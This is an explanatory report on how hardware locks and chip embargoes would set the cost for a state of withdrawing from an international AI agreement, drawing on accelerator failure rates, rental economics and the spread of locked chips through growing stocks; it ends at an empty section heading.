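# How long hardware exit costs last: chip ageing, fab lead times and withdrawal from AI agreements

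## What a hardware exit cost is and why it changes over time

A hardware exit cost is the difference between the computing capacity a state would have if it stayed in an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) and the capacity it would have if it withdrew. The idea comes from proposals to govern AI through accelerators, the chips built for the large parallel calculations that AI requires, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors. Developers of leading models need many thousands of accelerators, and very few companies can make them. An agreement could use that scarcity to discourage states from leaving, either by cutting off new chips to any state that leaves or by fitting the chips with a lock that the other members control.

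No such agreement exists, but two proposals show what one might contain. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that had failed to satisfy an international inspectorate, while compliant members could keep buying them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training and keep every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in monitored facilities. (An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre accelerator, and is used to count different kinds of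 chips together.) In their notes on withdrawal, they consider locks that need the approval of several parties, so that the others could disable the chips of a state that leaves.

A hypothetical state joined an agreement like this some years ago and makes no accelerators itself. Its installed base, meaning all the accelerators in its working data centres, is 100,000 H100-equivalents. Of these, 10,000 are older chips bought before locks existed. The other 90,000 are locked chips, which need continuing authorisation from outside the state and slow down or stop without it. The state imports another 30,000 every year. These figures are invented and rounded to keep the arithmetic easy. The government now wants to train a model that the agreement forbids, and asks how much computing power the country would have the day after withdrawal and some years later.

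### How a lock would work

The simplest lock is an operating licence, also called offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides it into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The licence is a digital file that permits a stated amount of computing. The meter measures the chip's work as it runs, for example in clock cycles or data moved to memory. When the allowance runs out, the throttle slows the chip or shuts it down until the owner loads a new licence. The owner cannot create that licence, because the chip accepts only a file with the issuer's cryptographic signature. The issuer signs with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature against a matching public key stored in memory that the owner cannot change. Each licence can also name one device and carry a serial number, so that it cannot be used on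 another chip or reused on the same one.

Designers choose how far a chip's performance falls when its licence expires. RAND, a US research organisation, has described a version in which the chip drops to 1 per cent of its computational performance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Other designs stop the chip outright.

A chip with an expiring licence stops working unless the licence is renewed, so nobody has to send it an order to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that such an order would be unreliable, since the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block it. If a state withdraws, the remaining members need only stop signing renewals, and its licences will run out even if it expels the inspectors and cuts the chips' network connections. How soon this happens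 depends partly on how the licence is measured. If it runs on calendar time, the whole stock lapses within one renewal period of the last signature. If it runs on work done, the state can stretch its last licences by switching off most of its chips and saving the allowance for the jobs it cares about.

Petrie and colleagues propose a more elaborate device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It seals the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can block the accelerator's operations. The guarantee processor can enforce a ruleset, such as a limit on the computing used for any one model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes rulesets that change only when all the participating states, or some large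 fraction of them, have signed the new version. Each version expires after a set period, three months in the paper's example. The device then locks down or permits only a narrow set of uses, unless the owner installs a newer version or enough of the signatories extend the old one.

Operating licences let the other members withhold licences from the imagined state's chips alone. A ruleset applies to every member, and it would still apply to the state's chips after the state renounced the agreement, because the state cannot rewrite it alone. Its 90,000 locked units would keep running until the current version of the ruleset expired, but they could not be used for the forbidden training run that the state left to carry out. If the fallback rules allow the use of models that the members have already approved as safe, the state might keep most of its everyday AI services after the expiry and lose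 only the ability to develop new models.

The exit cost also depends heavily on whose signatures can renew a chip's licence. Aarne and Petrie mention a licence that any one of several major states could issue, which protects chip owners against a single hostile government. But if the withdrawing state is one of those issuers, it can keep renewing its own chips indefinitely, and the lock would not constrain it. If every state's signature were required, a departing state could disable everyone's chips, including its own, by refusing to sign. A lock meant to constrain a major power must therefore require enough signatures that the departing state and its allies cannot renew licences alone, but few enough that the remaining members can.

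Hardware locks of this kind are still being designed. Aarne, Fist and Withers describe a security module that blocks any chip without an up-to-date operating licence in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. At the end of the same year, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) found no widely deployed technical means of preventing an unauthorised user from running an AI chip after export. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. Ansari, who surveyed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026, classes off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning plausible ideas without working prototypes, and rates multi-party control over training runs lower, as speculative. The second rating matters more here because an agreement between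 rivals would need a lock with several keyholders. In the US, a draft of the Chip Security Act, as described in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, avoids mandatory kill switches and leaves throttling to a later feasibility study. Even after a decision to go ahead, Petrie and Aarne (2025) expect in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that chips with built-in locks would take years to displace older ones. A capable and determined state might defeat a lock, so any figure for the exit cost the lock imposes on it is an upper estimate.

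### Lock loss and supply loss

The exit cost has two parts. Lock loss comes from chips already held that stop working, and supply loss comes from no longer receiving new chips.

Assuming RAND's floor of 1 per cent, the state's 90,000 locked units do the work of 900 once the last licence lapses. With its 10,000 older units, the state has 10,900 H100-equivalents left, about 11 per cent of what it had, so the lock loss is 89,100. If the licences lapse soon after withdrawal, the supply loss is still close to zero, because the state has missed hardly any shipments.

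Two years later, the supply loss is 60,000 units, which the state would have received by then if it had stayed. The lock loss has fallen, although the disabled chips still do not work. Suppose that the state, had it stayed, would by then have retired 30,000 of its locked units, because they had broken down or because newer chips did the same work for less electricity. Those units no longer count towards the exit cost. The lock loss is therefore 99 per cent of the remaining 60,000, or 59,400, and the whole exit cost is 119,400 units. A few years after that, the state would have scrapped nearly all the disabled chips anyway.

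The same reckoning in general form, for a date *t* years after withdrawal, is:

E(t) = (1 − f) · K(t) + M(t) − D(t)

Here K(t) is the capacity of the locked chips that the state holds at withdrawal and would still be running *t* years later if it had stayed a member, and f is the fraction of their performance that remains after the lapse. M(t) is the capacity of the imports that it would have received since withdrawal as a member and would still be using. D(t) is the capacity it has produced for itself beyond what it would have produced as a member. The first term is the lock loss, the second is the supply loss, and the third offsets both. The formula omits the older unlocked chips because the state has them whether it leaves or stays.

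The formula counts only computing capacity. Sanctions and visa bans, which Scher and colleagues also list as means of enforcement, would add to the exit cost, as would any danger the state brings on itself by restarting a race. The government would weigh all of this against what it hopes to gain from the forbidden model.

The remaining members can impose lock loss by withholding a signature that chips already inside the departing country need. Supply loss requires every producer of accelerators to keep refusing a willing buyer. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a shared list of countries to which members would restrict exports of AI chips, and judge that this arrangement looks hard to make robust against a member that later decides to break it. If one producer gives way after two years, the supply loss stops growing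 and begins to shrink. The lock is of limited use without the embargo, because a state that can buy unrestricted chips elsewhere will replace its locked ones as fast as it can pay for them. An embargo without a lock is also weak, because the state keeps all its existing chips and feels the loss only as they age.

### Leaving gradually

Aarne and Petrie write that one of the main advantages of a ruleset is that no participant can suddenly abandon the agreement. They concede that states "capable of independent semiconductor production" could still leave gradually by going back to making AI chips without FlexHEG, but say this would give the others a chance to react.

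The argument in that passage depends mostly on how long "gradually" is, and Aarne and Petrie give no number. If a state could replace its locked chips in six months, the others would have time to protest but do little else. Over ten years, they could negotiate, build up their own capacity, or wait for the government to change. A footnote to the passage suggests that replacement could take a long time, because no single state currently has a full domestic supply chain for frontier chips, and members might deliberately spread production so that no state or bloc could make them alone. Scher and colleagues rely on a similar delay when they discuss destroying existing chips instead of monitoring them. A rogue actor would then have to learn to produce its own, "a lengthy and conspicuous process", though they doubt that the extra safety would be worth the loss of all AI chips.

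How long the exit cost lasts is an empirical question, and the answer depends mostly on two processes. One is chip ageing. After a withdrawal, ageing lowers K(t), as in the example, and also wears out the unlocked chips the state has fallen back on. Before a withdrawal, a member has to keep replacing old accelerators, which renews the loss it would face by leaving as long as the replacements are imported and locked. The exit cost therefore depends on when a state leaves as well as on how much time has passed since.

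The other process is building fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. D(t) stays at zero until a fab delivers usable accelerators in volume, and the build time is the number of years from the decision to build until that point. A state can start building before it withdraws, either openly or under cover of a civilian chip programme, and any work it completes by then shortens the period in which it has neither imports nor a substitute. Even work done during a formal notice period, which Scher and colleagues set at twelve months, would shorten that gap.

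Some writers on chip policy see this leverage as a lasting deterrent, but others disagree. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argues similarly, outside any treaty, that the United States could keep its advantage permanently by renting out the chips it now sells. The supplier can end access to a rented chip, as it can with a locked one. The commentary also reports the opposing claim, common among supporters of exports, that denying China chips would only speed up the development of Chinese alternatives.

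That claim leads to the second view, that the leverage is available only for a limited and shrinking time. Ansari argues that all hardware governance depends on advanced chip-making being concentrated in a few firms, and that China is investing in its own industry to end its dependence on them. He cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up the rival's own innovation. He also quotes Belfield, who thinks Chinese self-sufficiency is "years if not decades away", a range wide enough to be consistent with either view. However, Ansari is describing the period in which the chip-producing countries could still get locks adopted. Locks already in a state's data centres stay in place when chip-making spreads to more countries, but the supply loss shrinks because the state can buy chips elsewhere or make its own.

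Both views must accept that K(t) falls to zero within the working life of a chip, so the lock loss from any one withdrawal is temporary. They differ on D(t). The deterrent lasts only if domestic production stays well below the lost imports, which would have improved every year, for as long as governments plan ahead. For the window to close, the state's fabs must catch up, or at least make enough chips to train the model for which it left the agreement.

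## How long AI accelerators stay useful

Published estimates of how long an accelerator lasts run from one year to nine or more, partly because people measure different things. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks for good. Its economic life ends when it earns less than it costs to power and house. Its frontier life ends when developers stop training the largest models on it. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads the purchase price on the books.

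The exit cost depends on both the economic and the physical lifetimes of chips. A member can buy replacements, so it will usually scrap chips for economic reasons, well before they break. Those retirements determine how fast K(t), the locked capacity in the exit-cost formula, falls. A state that has left must keep its unlocked chips running until they fail.

### Failure and repair

The failure rate that most people quote, 9 per cent a year, comes from a single training run. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100s, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists what interrupted the job over 54 days. Of 419 unexpected interruptions, Meta attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor that keeps it supplied with data. Dividing those 220 events by the number of chips and scaling up to a year gives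 the familiar rate:

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.09

Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, called this an annualised failure rate and extended it to about 27 per cent over three years. But Meta was counting interruptions to a job, which do not always mean that a chip has failed for good. The GPUs in such a run work in step, so one fault can force the whole job to restart, and the same GPU can cause several restarts. Staff had to make significant interventions only three times in the 54 days. Automated systems handled the other interruptions, presumably by restarting servers or swapping in spares.

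*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyses two and a half years of error logs from Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. If the link between two GPUs fails, or a GPU's control processor stops responding, operators can clear the fault by resetting the GPU or rebooting its server. A GPU that loses its internal connection to the server often has only a loose contact.

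Memory faults can be permanent, but the chip can work around many of them. The A100 (Nvidia's 2020 model) and the H100 carry spare rows of memory, and after an uncorrectable error the chip substitutes a spare row for the faulty one. The substitution fails if no spares remain in that part of the memory. Engineers at the Delta supercomputer replace GPUs that keep reporting such failures, but few GPUs do. Among 848 GPUs of the A100's generation, Cui and colleagues link most of the uncorrectable errors to six GPUs and most of the failed substitutions to four, and think the engineers probably replaced them. One defective GPU produced about three-fifths of the 63,253 errors in the study, so the raw error count is a poor guide to how many GPUs were faulty.

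Engineers at Delta replaced only four of 448 A100s over 895 days and two of 608 H100s over 146 days, according to *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026). Those are annual replacement rates of 0.36 per cent for the A100 and 0.82 per cent for the H100. The H100 rate rests on two cards, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1 and 3 per cent. Delta's chips were also lightly used. Cui and colleagues found average utilisation of about 51 per cent for the A100s and 20 per cent for the H100s, which were still new to the system.

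Companies that train large models work their chips harder. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months of operation at two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s between them. One had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the other 2.34. With eight GPUs to a server, the higher rate comes to about 0.3 failures per GPU a year, but many of these had causes other than worn-out chips, including network links, file systems and a driver bug. Staff swapped out GPUs about three times as often on the first cluster, and Kokolis and colleagues suggest that heavier workloads there may explain the difference.

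Meta's later paper *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, compared with about 3.8 in the Llama 3 run. HBM caused 155 of the 678 interruptions and faulty GPU computation caused 50. Again assuming eight GPUs to a server, these two causes come to about 3 per cent per GPU a year, a third of the Llama 3 rate. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the improvement to earlier fixes for particular faults and "the aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Isolation prevents interruptions by removing suspect chips from the job, so a state without replacements would lose capacity.

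Unlike these studies, the records of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, cover a machine's whole life. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its GPUs. The first failure was an uncorrectable memory error in 3,093 of them and a lost internal connection in 1,127, which together make up 22 per cent of the GPUs over nearly seven years. Many of these faults were permanent. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) reports that both kinds were signs of failing resistors on the circuit boards and often led to replacement.

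GPUs near the top of Titan's cabinets failed sooner than those near the bottom, where cold air entered. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke reads the survival curves for the bottom, best-cooled cage of each cabinet as showing that over 95 per cent of its GPUs survived three years. After six years, over 90 per cent had survived in the lowest positions in the cage and over 60 per cent in the highest.

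| Fleet | Event counted | Approximate rate per GPU a year |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run, 16,384 H100s | Job interruptions from faulty GPUs and HBM | 9% |
| Later Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs | Job interruptions from faulty GPU computation and HBM | 3% |
| Titan, 19,319 older GPUs | First serious fault, often leading to replacement | 3% |
| Delta, 608 H100s | Cards replaced | 0.8% |
| Delta, 448 A100s | Cards replaced | 0.4% |

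The much shorter estimate of one to three years has a weak source. Shilov took it from a social media post by an investor account, Tech Fund, which quoted an unnamed architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The architect said a GPU under the usual load of a cloud data centre would last one or two years, three at most. Shilov could not verify the architect's identity. Goedecke thinks the quotation came from a paid interview with a firm that sells insiders' views to investors, where there is an incentive to sound confident. Google has since said it runs TPUs seven or eight years old at full utilisation.

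In February 2026, Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business AWS, said at a Cisco conference that AWS was still using its A100 servers. Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026) reports that he said AWS had never retired one and that they were sold out. Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman said space data centers likely to take longer* reports that AWS had retired none except through breakdown or end of life. The second version allows for any number of broken servers, so the remark is better evidence of how long A100s stay economically useful than of how long they physically last. It shows that a large cloud company was not scrapping working A100s more than five years after their launch.

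A loss of 1 to 3 per cent a year seems a reasonable estimate for a well-cooled fleet in its first five or six years, with 9 per cent as a pessimistic case. This estimate could be too low for recent chips. The H100 draws around 700 watts, and nobody has yet run one for five years because it went on sale in late 2022.

### Frontier life

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of AI models and hardware, has measured how long developers use a chip design for the largest training runs. It counts from the design's release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. A frontier model here is one that was among the ten largest by training computation when it came out.

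Epoch AI excluded any design that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, since developers might use it for another. It chose seven months because 95 per cent of the gaps between successive frontier runs on the same design were shorter. This left five designs from Nvidia's V100 of 2017 onwards, with a median frontier life of 3.9 years and a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Seven earlier designs had a median of 2.6 years, but developers at that time spread their work over many kinds of chip.

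Five designs are a small sample, and the method excludes any still in frontier use, which may turn out to last the longest. Using publication dates slightly overstates lifespans, because companies often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it. Lifespans are also counted from the design's release, so a state that buys a chip two years after release can expect about two years of frontier use.

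A chip design drops out of the top ten because developers have moved to something faster and the largest runs have grown, but its chips can still do as much computation as before. Under an agreement that capped the size of training runs, as Scher and colleagues propose, the frontier would move more slowly, and old chips might stay in use there much longer. A state that left the agreement to train one forbidden model would need enough working chips for the job, and those chips could be well over 3.9 years old.

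### When a working chip is worth retiring

The purchase price has no bearing on when to retire a chip, because switching it off does not bring the money back. An owner who rents chips out has reason to keep one running as long as

p · u > c

where p is the rent per hour, u is the share of hours for which a customer pays, and c is the hourly cost of power and hosting.

The A100, for example, is now six years old. Zeoli gives its rent as $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, down from $4.10 at launch. Power costs about $0.05 an hour and colocation, meaning space and cooling in a data centre, about $0.36. If customers pay for 70 per cent of the hours but the owner pays these costs for every hour, then at the lowest rent the chip brings in an average of 71 cents an hour and costs 41, a surplus of about $2,700 a year. Retiring it makes financial sense once the rent falls below 59 cents.

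Zeoli estimates that A100 rents fall by 18 per cent a year. If that continues, the rent will reach the break-even level of 59 cents in about three years from the bottom of the current range and five years from the top, when the chip is roughly nine to eleven years old. Higher electricity prices would not shorten this period much, because tripling them raises the break-even rent only to 73 cents. Staff and repair costs would shorten it somewhat. Buyers seem to expect a similar lifespan. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in GPUs, has signed A100 contracts running into 2029.

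Cloud companies have retired earlier Nvidia chips at comparable ages. According to Zeoli, Google shut down its last P100s nine years after launch and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight, and neither company did so because the chips had stopped working.

If a data centre is short of power or space, though, its owner may make more money by scrapping a profitable old chip for a newer one that earns much more from the same electricity. Goedecke gives the example of Nvidia's B100, which supposedly draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times the work. He says Titan closed for a similar reason, because its operators preferred to spend the money on its successor, Summit.

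*AI Chip Lifespans*, written in December 2025 by Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues from the resale and rental markets that chips lose their value sooner than their owners assume. Nvidia had answered worries about chip lifespans by pointing to second-hand demand. Once a chip is too slow for frontier training, it can be used for inference (running finished models for users) and later for general scientific computing.

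Kshirsagar replies that this could justify accounting lives of five or six years only if three conditions hold. First, there must be enough buyers for the old chips at meaningful prices. He doubts this, since Nvidia was selling over $115 billion of data-centre hardware a year and most businesses rent their computing. He adds that buyers also need a data centre to put the chips in, so the potential buyers are largely the same companies as the sellers. Second, new supply must not swamp the second-hand market, yet Nvidia releases a better generation about once a year. He compares this to Tesla's cuts to its new-car prices, which lowered the value of used ones. Third, rents must show strong demand for older chips, but he found H100s at $2.10 an hour and A100s at $1.35, which he took to be running costs plus a small margin.

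His argument about rents depends on what it costs to run a chip. Zeoli estimates about 40 cents an hour, so an A100 renting at $1.35 an hour was earning more than three times its running costs. That estimate covers only power and colocation, so the true margin would be thinner, but probably not negligible.

Other writers dispute that demand for older chips is weak. Alpine Macro, an investment research firm quoted by Ma (2025) in *What happens to old AI chips?*, argued that inference often does not need the latest hardware and that better software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was originally. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) describes a "value cascade" in which a GPU spends two years on training, two on real-time inference and two on less urgent work. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* adds that models anyone can download and run give older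 GPUs a further use. Neither Ornn nor SiliconANGLE is disinterested, since Ornn sells data on GPU prices and SiliconANGLE discloses that many companies in its analysis are sponsors.

Rents have mostly risen since Kshirsagar wrote. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a Korean news article from September, that the H100's rent rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in a month. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 for actual transactions and a median of $3.53 for advertised offers. The latest reports conflict. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, while EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that H100 rents rose in the last week of November.

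The Korean report attributes September's rise to a shortage of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, which sent buyers back to the H100. So the second of Kshirsagar's conditions can hold for a time, even in an open market, when manufacturers cannot meet demand. Rents could fall again once they do. But Kshirsagar is mainly concerned with whether old chips are worth as much as companies record in their accounts, and he accepts that they will sell at some price. A chip can lose most of its market value and still run for years. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in 2023 earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and would earn about $12,000 in its fourth, for the same hours of work.

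Accounting lives are a poor guide to how long accelerators stay useful. The large cloud companies lengthened theirs from three or four years to six by 2023. Amazon then cut the life of some of its servers to five years from the start of 2025, because AI was making new hardware arrive faster. Among the specialist GPU clouds, SiliconANGLE lists CoreWeave at six years, Lambda at five and Nebius at four. The investor Michael Burry thinks such schedules overstate profits, and Ma reports his estimate that the big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Even if he is right, a chip can keep working after its book value reaches zero.

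### Chips without replacements

A chip becomes economically obsolete only when its owner can get a better one. A state under embargo cannot replace its A100s with Blackwell chips, so it has no reason to scrap them because a Blackwell does more work per watt. It will also value the A100s' output more when computing power is scarce. September's rise in H100 rents was a mild case of this effect. Such a state would retire a chip only when it failed or when its work was no longer worth the electricity.

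Physical failure rates therefore determine how many of the state's unlocked chips keep working. The imagined state in the previous section had 10,000. If 1 per cent failed each year, about 9,500 would still work after five years. At 3 per cent a year, about 8,600 would remain, and at the pessimistic 9 per cent, about 6,200. If GPUs did last only three years at most, none would still work by then. If the state's chips had no locks and it faced only an embargo, the same percentages would apply to its entire installed base.

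A state that leaves an AI agreement will keep running old chips that it would have scrapped as a member. The formula leaves out this effect, which slightly reduces the exit cost.

But the failure rates come from operators who could call on the supplier for repairs. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs whose operators repair confirmed faults or return the hardware to the manufacturer. *SIGMA* (2025) found that repair times at another cluster, with roughly 2,000 accelerators, depended mainly on the outside supplier's servicing schedule. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the supplier. Without supplier repairs, some faults now counted as temporary would become permanent.

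The state would also need spare machines. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of cluster failures, models the usual practice, in which operators replace a failed server from a pool of spares, try an automated repair, and send the server for slower manual work if that fails. When the pool is empty, a large training job stalls until a server comes back. Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems need 5 to 20 per cent more capacity than the job uses. A state that cannot buy spares has to take them from its working stock, so its largest job cannot use all its working chips.

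It would have an unusual source of spare parts in the servers that house its 90,000 disabled chips. In the later Meta job, storage drives, network equipment and devices on the servers' internal connections caused 28 per cent of interruptions. Technicians could replace many of these parts with ones from a server whose accelerators had locked. They could do much less about faulty HBM, the largest single cause of interruptions in that job, because manufacturers bond it into the same package as the processor.

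The state can also make its chips last longer by running them less hard. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) found that failures recur on the same machines, one of which lost contact with its GPUs three times in ten months. It recommends giving such machines short jobs that are easy to repeat, or lowering their clock speeds. Judging by Titan, good cooling would help too. Slower clocks and lighter workloads give up some computing now for more later, and a government in a hurry to train its forbidden model might not accept that.

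If the state's own engineers could achieve software gains similar to those Alpine Macro reports for the A100, they would more than make up for several years of hardware failures. But the engineers would have to maintain the old software themselves once the supplier stopped supporting it. Nvidia, for example, dropped the V100's generation from its main programming toolkit after eight years.

A shared defect would be harder to deal with than scattered failures, because many chips would fail at around the same time. Titan's operators could fit new boards when the resistors on the old ones failed. If a similar weakness appeared in the state's chips after four or five years, the state could replace them only with chips from its own fabs.

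## How the mix of old and new chips sets the size of the locked stock

A country's installed base of accelerators can stay young for as long as the country keeps buying. If purchases are growing quickly, most of its computing capacity comes from nearly new chips. The mix of old and new chips affects how much a member would lose by leaving, because chips sold before locks existed have none, and only later purchases add to the locked stock.

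### The age-mix formula

Suppose that a country's purchases, measured in H100-equivalents, have grown by a factor g every year for a long time, and that it has never retired a chip. If it bought P units in the past year, it bought P/g in the year before, P/g² in the year before that, and so on. Its whole stock is therefore

P · (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …) = P · g / (g − 1)

The stock is a fixed multiple of the latest year's purchases, so it also grows by a factor g every year. The stock of *a* years ago was g^(−a) times today's, and everything else is newer:

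share of the stock bought in the last *a* years = 1 − g^(−a)

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, 60 per cent of the world's capacity is less than a year old, 84 per cent less than two years and 94 per cent less than three. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold a year, when Nvidia's H100 was new. The signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

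The formula's results are close to sales estimates. The quarterly figures in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* add up to about 16.5 million H100-equivalents sold between the start of 2022 and September 2025. About 70 per cent of that capacity was sold in the last 12 months and 94 per cent in the last 24. In January 2026, Epoch AI calculated a growth rate of 3.3 times a year for these data. At that rate, the formula gives 70 and 91 per cent. The estimates omit some manufacturers before 2024, so they slightly understate old capacity.

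The mix is older when measured by number of chips instead of capacity. Only about 53 per cent of the chips in those figures date from the last 12 months, which is lower than their share of capacity because newer chips are more powerful. Nvidia's B200, for example, counts as about 2.5 H100s. Inspectors looking for unlocked chips would therefore have more of them to find than one would expect from the capacity figures.

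Retirements hardly matter while purchases are growing this fast. If the owner scraps every chip at age L, the share becomes

(1 − g^(−a)) / (1 − g^(−L))

With g at 2.5 and a life of five years, counting retirements raises the one-year share only from 60 to 61 per cent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves retirements out of its totals because they have so little effect on a fast-growing stock. Retirements matter a great deal if the stock stops growing. As g approaches 1, the formula approaches a/L, so a country with a capped stock and a five-year replacement cycle renews a fifth of its capacity each year.

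| Years of purchases | Growing 2.5 times a year | Growing 1.5 times a year | Capped stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 38% | 20% |
| 2 | 84% | 64% | 40% |
| 3 | 94% | 81% | 60% |
| 4 | 97% | 92% | 80% |

The first column of percentages ignores retirements, and the other two assume a five-year life.

The age mix also determines how long the lock loss from a withdrawal lasts. Suppose that all of a state's chips have locks and that it would have retired each one after five years. If its stock was capped, it would have scrapped 40 per cent of those chips within two years of leaving, so K(t), the locked capacity in the exit-cost formula, falls by 40 per cent over those two years. If its purchases had been growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, most of its chips were new when it left, and K(t) falls by only about 5 per cent over the same period. After four years, K(t) is at 61 per cent of its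 original level in the growing stock and 20 per cent in the capped one.

### How quickly locks would spread

Once every new chip has a lock, the locked share of the stock after *a* years is 1 − g^(−a), where g is the factor by which purchases grow each year. The share reaches 90 per cent after ln 10 / ln g years, which is two and a half years if purchases grow 2.5-fold a year. Under a cap, it takes four and a half years. The imagined state, with 90,000 locked units out of 100,000, would have needed roughly that long to reach its position. If some manufacturers stayed outside the agreement and only a fraction q of new chips had locks, the locked share would be q times as large.

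Aarne, Fist and Withers think q could be close to 1 for the most advanced chips, because the whole supply chain for them is in a small number of allied countries. In January 2024, they estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of work to make the locks adequately secure. Ansari adds their estimate of another four years for enough chips to have the mechanisms, and puts the total at six to eight years or more.

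He argues that this may be too slow. Governments can insist on locks while chip-making stays concentrated enough, which he expects to last until about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the computing that a frontier model needs, and new training methods make it easier to spread a training run across several sites. He concludes that the timetable leaves "essentially no margin for delay". However, he does not derive the two dates from forecasts of what particular countries will be able to make.

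If purchases keep growing 2.5 times a year, 97 per cent of capacity would have locks after four years, so four years is a generous allowance for spreading them. Under a cap, a fifth of the stock would still be unlocked after four years. The next table applies the formula to Ansari's two dates, assuming that serious development starts at the beginning of 2027 and that every new chip has a lock as soon as development ends. The first figure in each pair is for purchases growing 2.5 times a year, and the second is for a capped stock.

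| Development time | First locked chips | Locked by start of 2032 | Locked by start of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Mid-2028 | 96% / 70% | Over 99% / 100% |
| 4 years | 2031 | 60% / 20% | 99% / 100% |
| 8 years | 2035 | None | 60% / 20% |

Ansari's worry is justified if development is slow, but much less so if it takes 18 months. The locks could also be useful before the full four years have passed, since one year of purchases could put them in most of a fast-growing stock. But the higher figures are probably too optimistic, because purchases that grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2027 to 2032 would end up about a hundred times as large, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If purchases grew by a factor of 1.5 a year instead, 87 per cent of the stock would be locked by 2032 in the 18-month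 case and 38 per cent in the four-year case.

An agreement that restrained AI development might also slow chip purchases, and so slow the spread of the locks it relied on. Members could avoid some of this delay by requiring locks in new chips several years before any cap took effect.

The eight-year row comes from a less hopeful estimate. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a blog post from early 2026, the report by Aarne, Fist and Withers implies four to eight years for fully tamper-proof locks. The post subtracts a year for progress since that report, adds three to five years to replace the chips in major data centres, and concludes that wide deployment could be feasible in about 2032 to 2037. It also says that FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 but that none were active when the post was written. Locks built into the chip would also have to wait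 for a new design, and Nvidia introduces a new data-centre architecture only every one to two years.

Ansari thinks that treaty verification does not need tamper-proof locks. He says it would be enough for tampering to leave traces that inspectors could find, much as nuclear inspectors rely on detecting violations. This standard is reasonable for a member that wants to cheat without getting caught. But a state that has withdrawn can expel the inspectors and attack its chips openly, so a lock meant to raise the cost of leaving has to withstand the attack. A state with a specialised laboratory could alter the circuits of individual chips, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands. He is more worried that a state might plant a weakness during design or manufacturing, which would affect a whole production run.

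### Locking chips already sold

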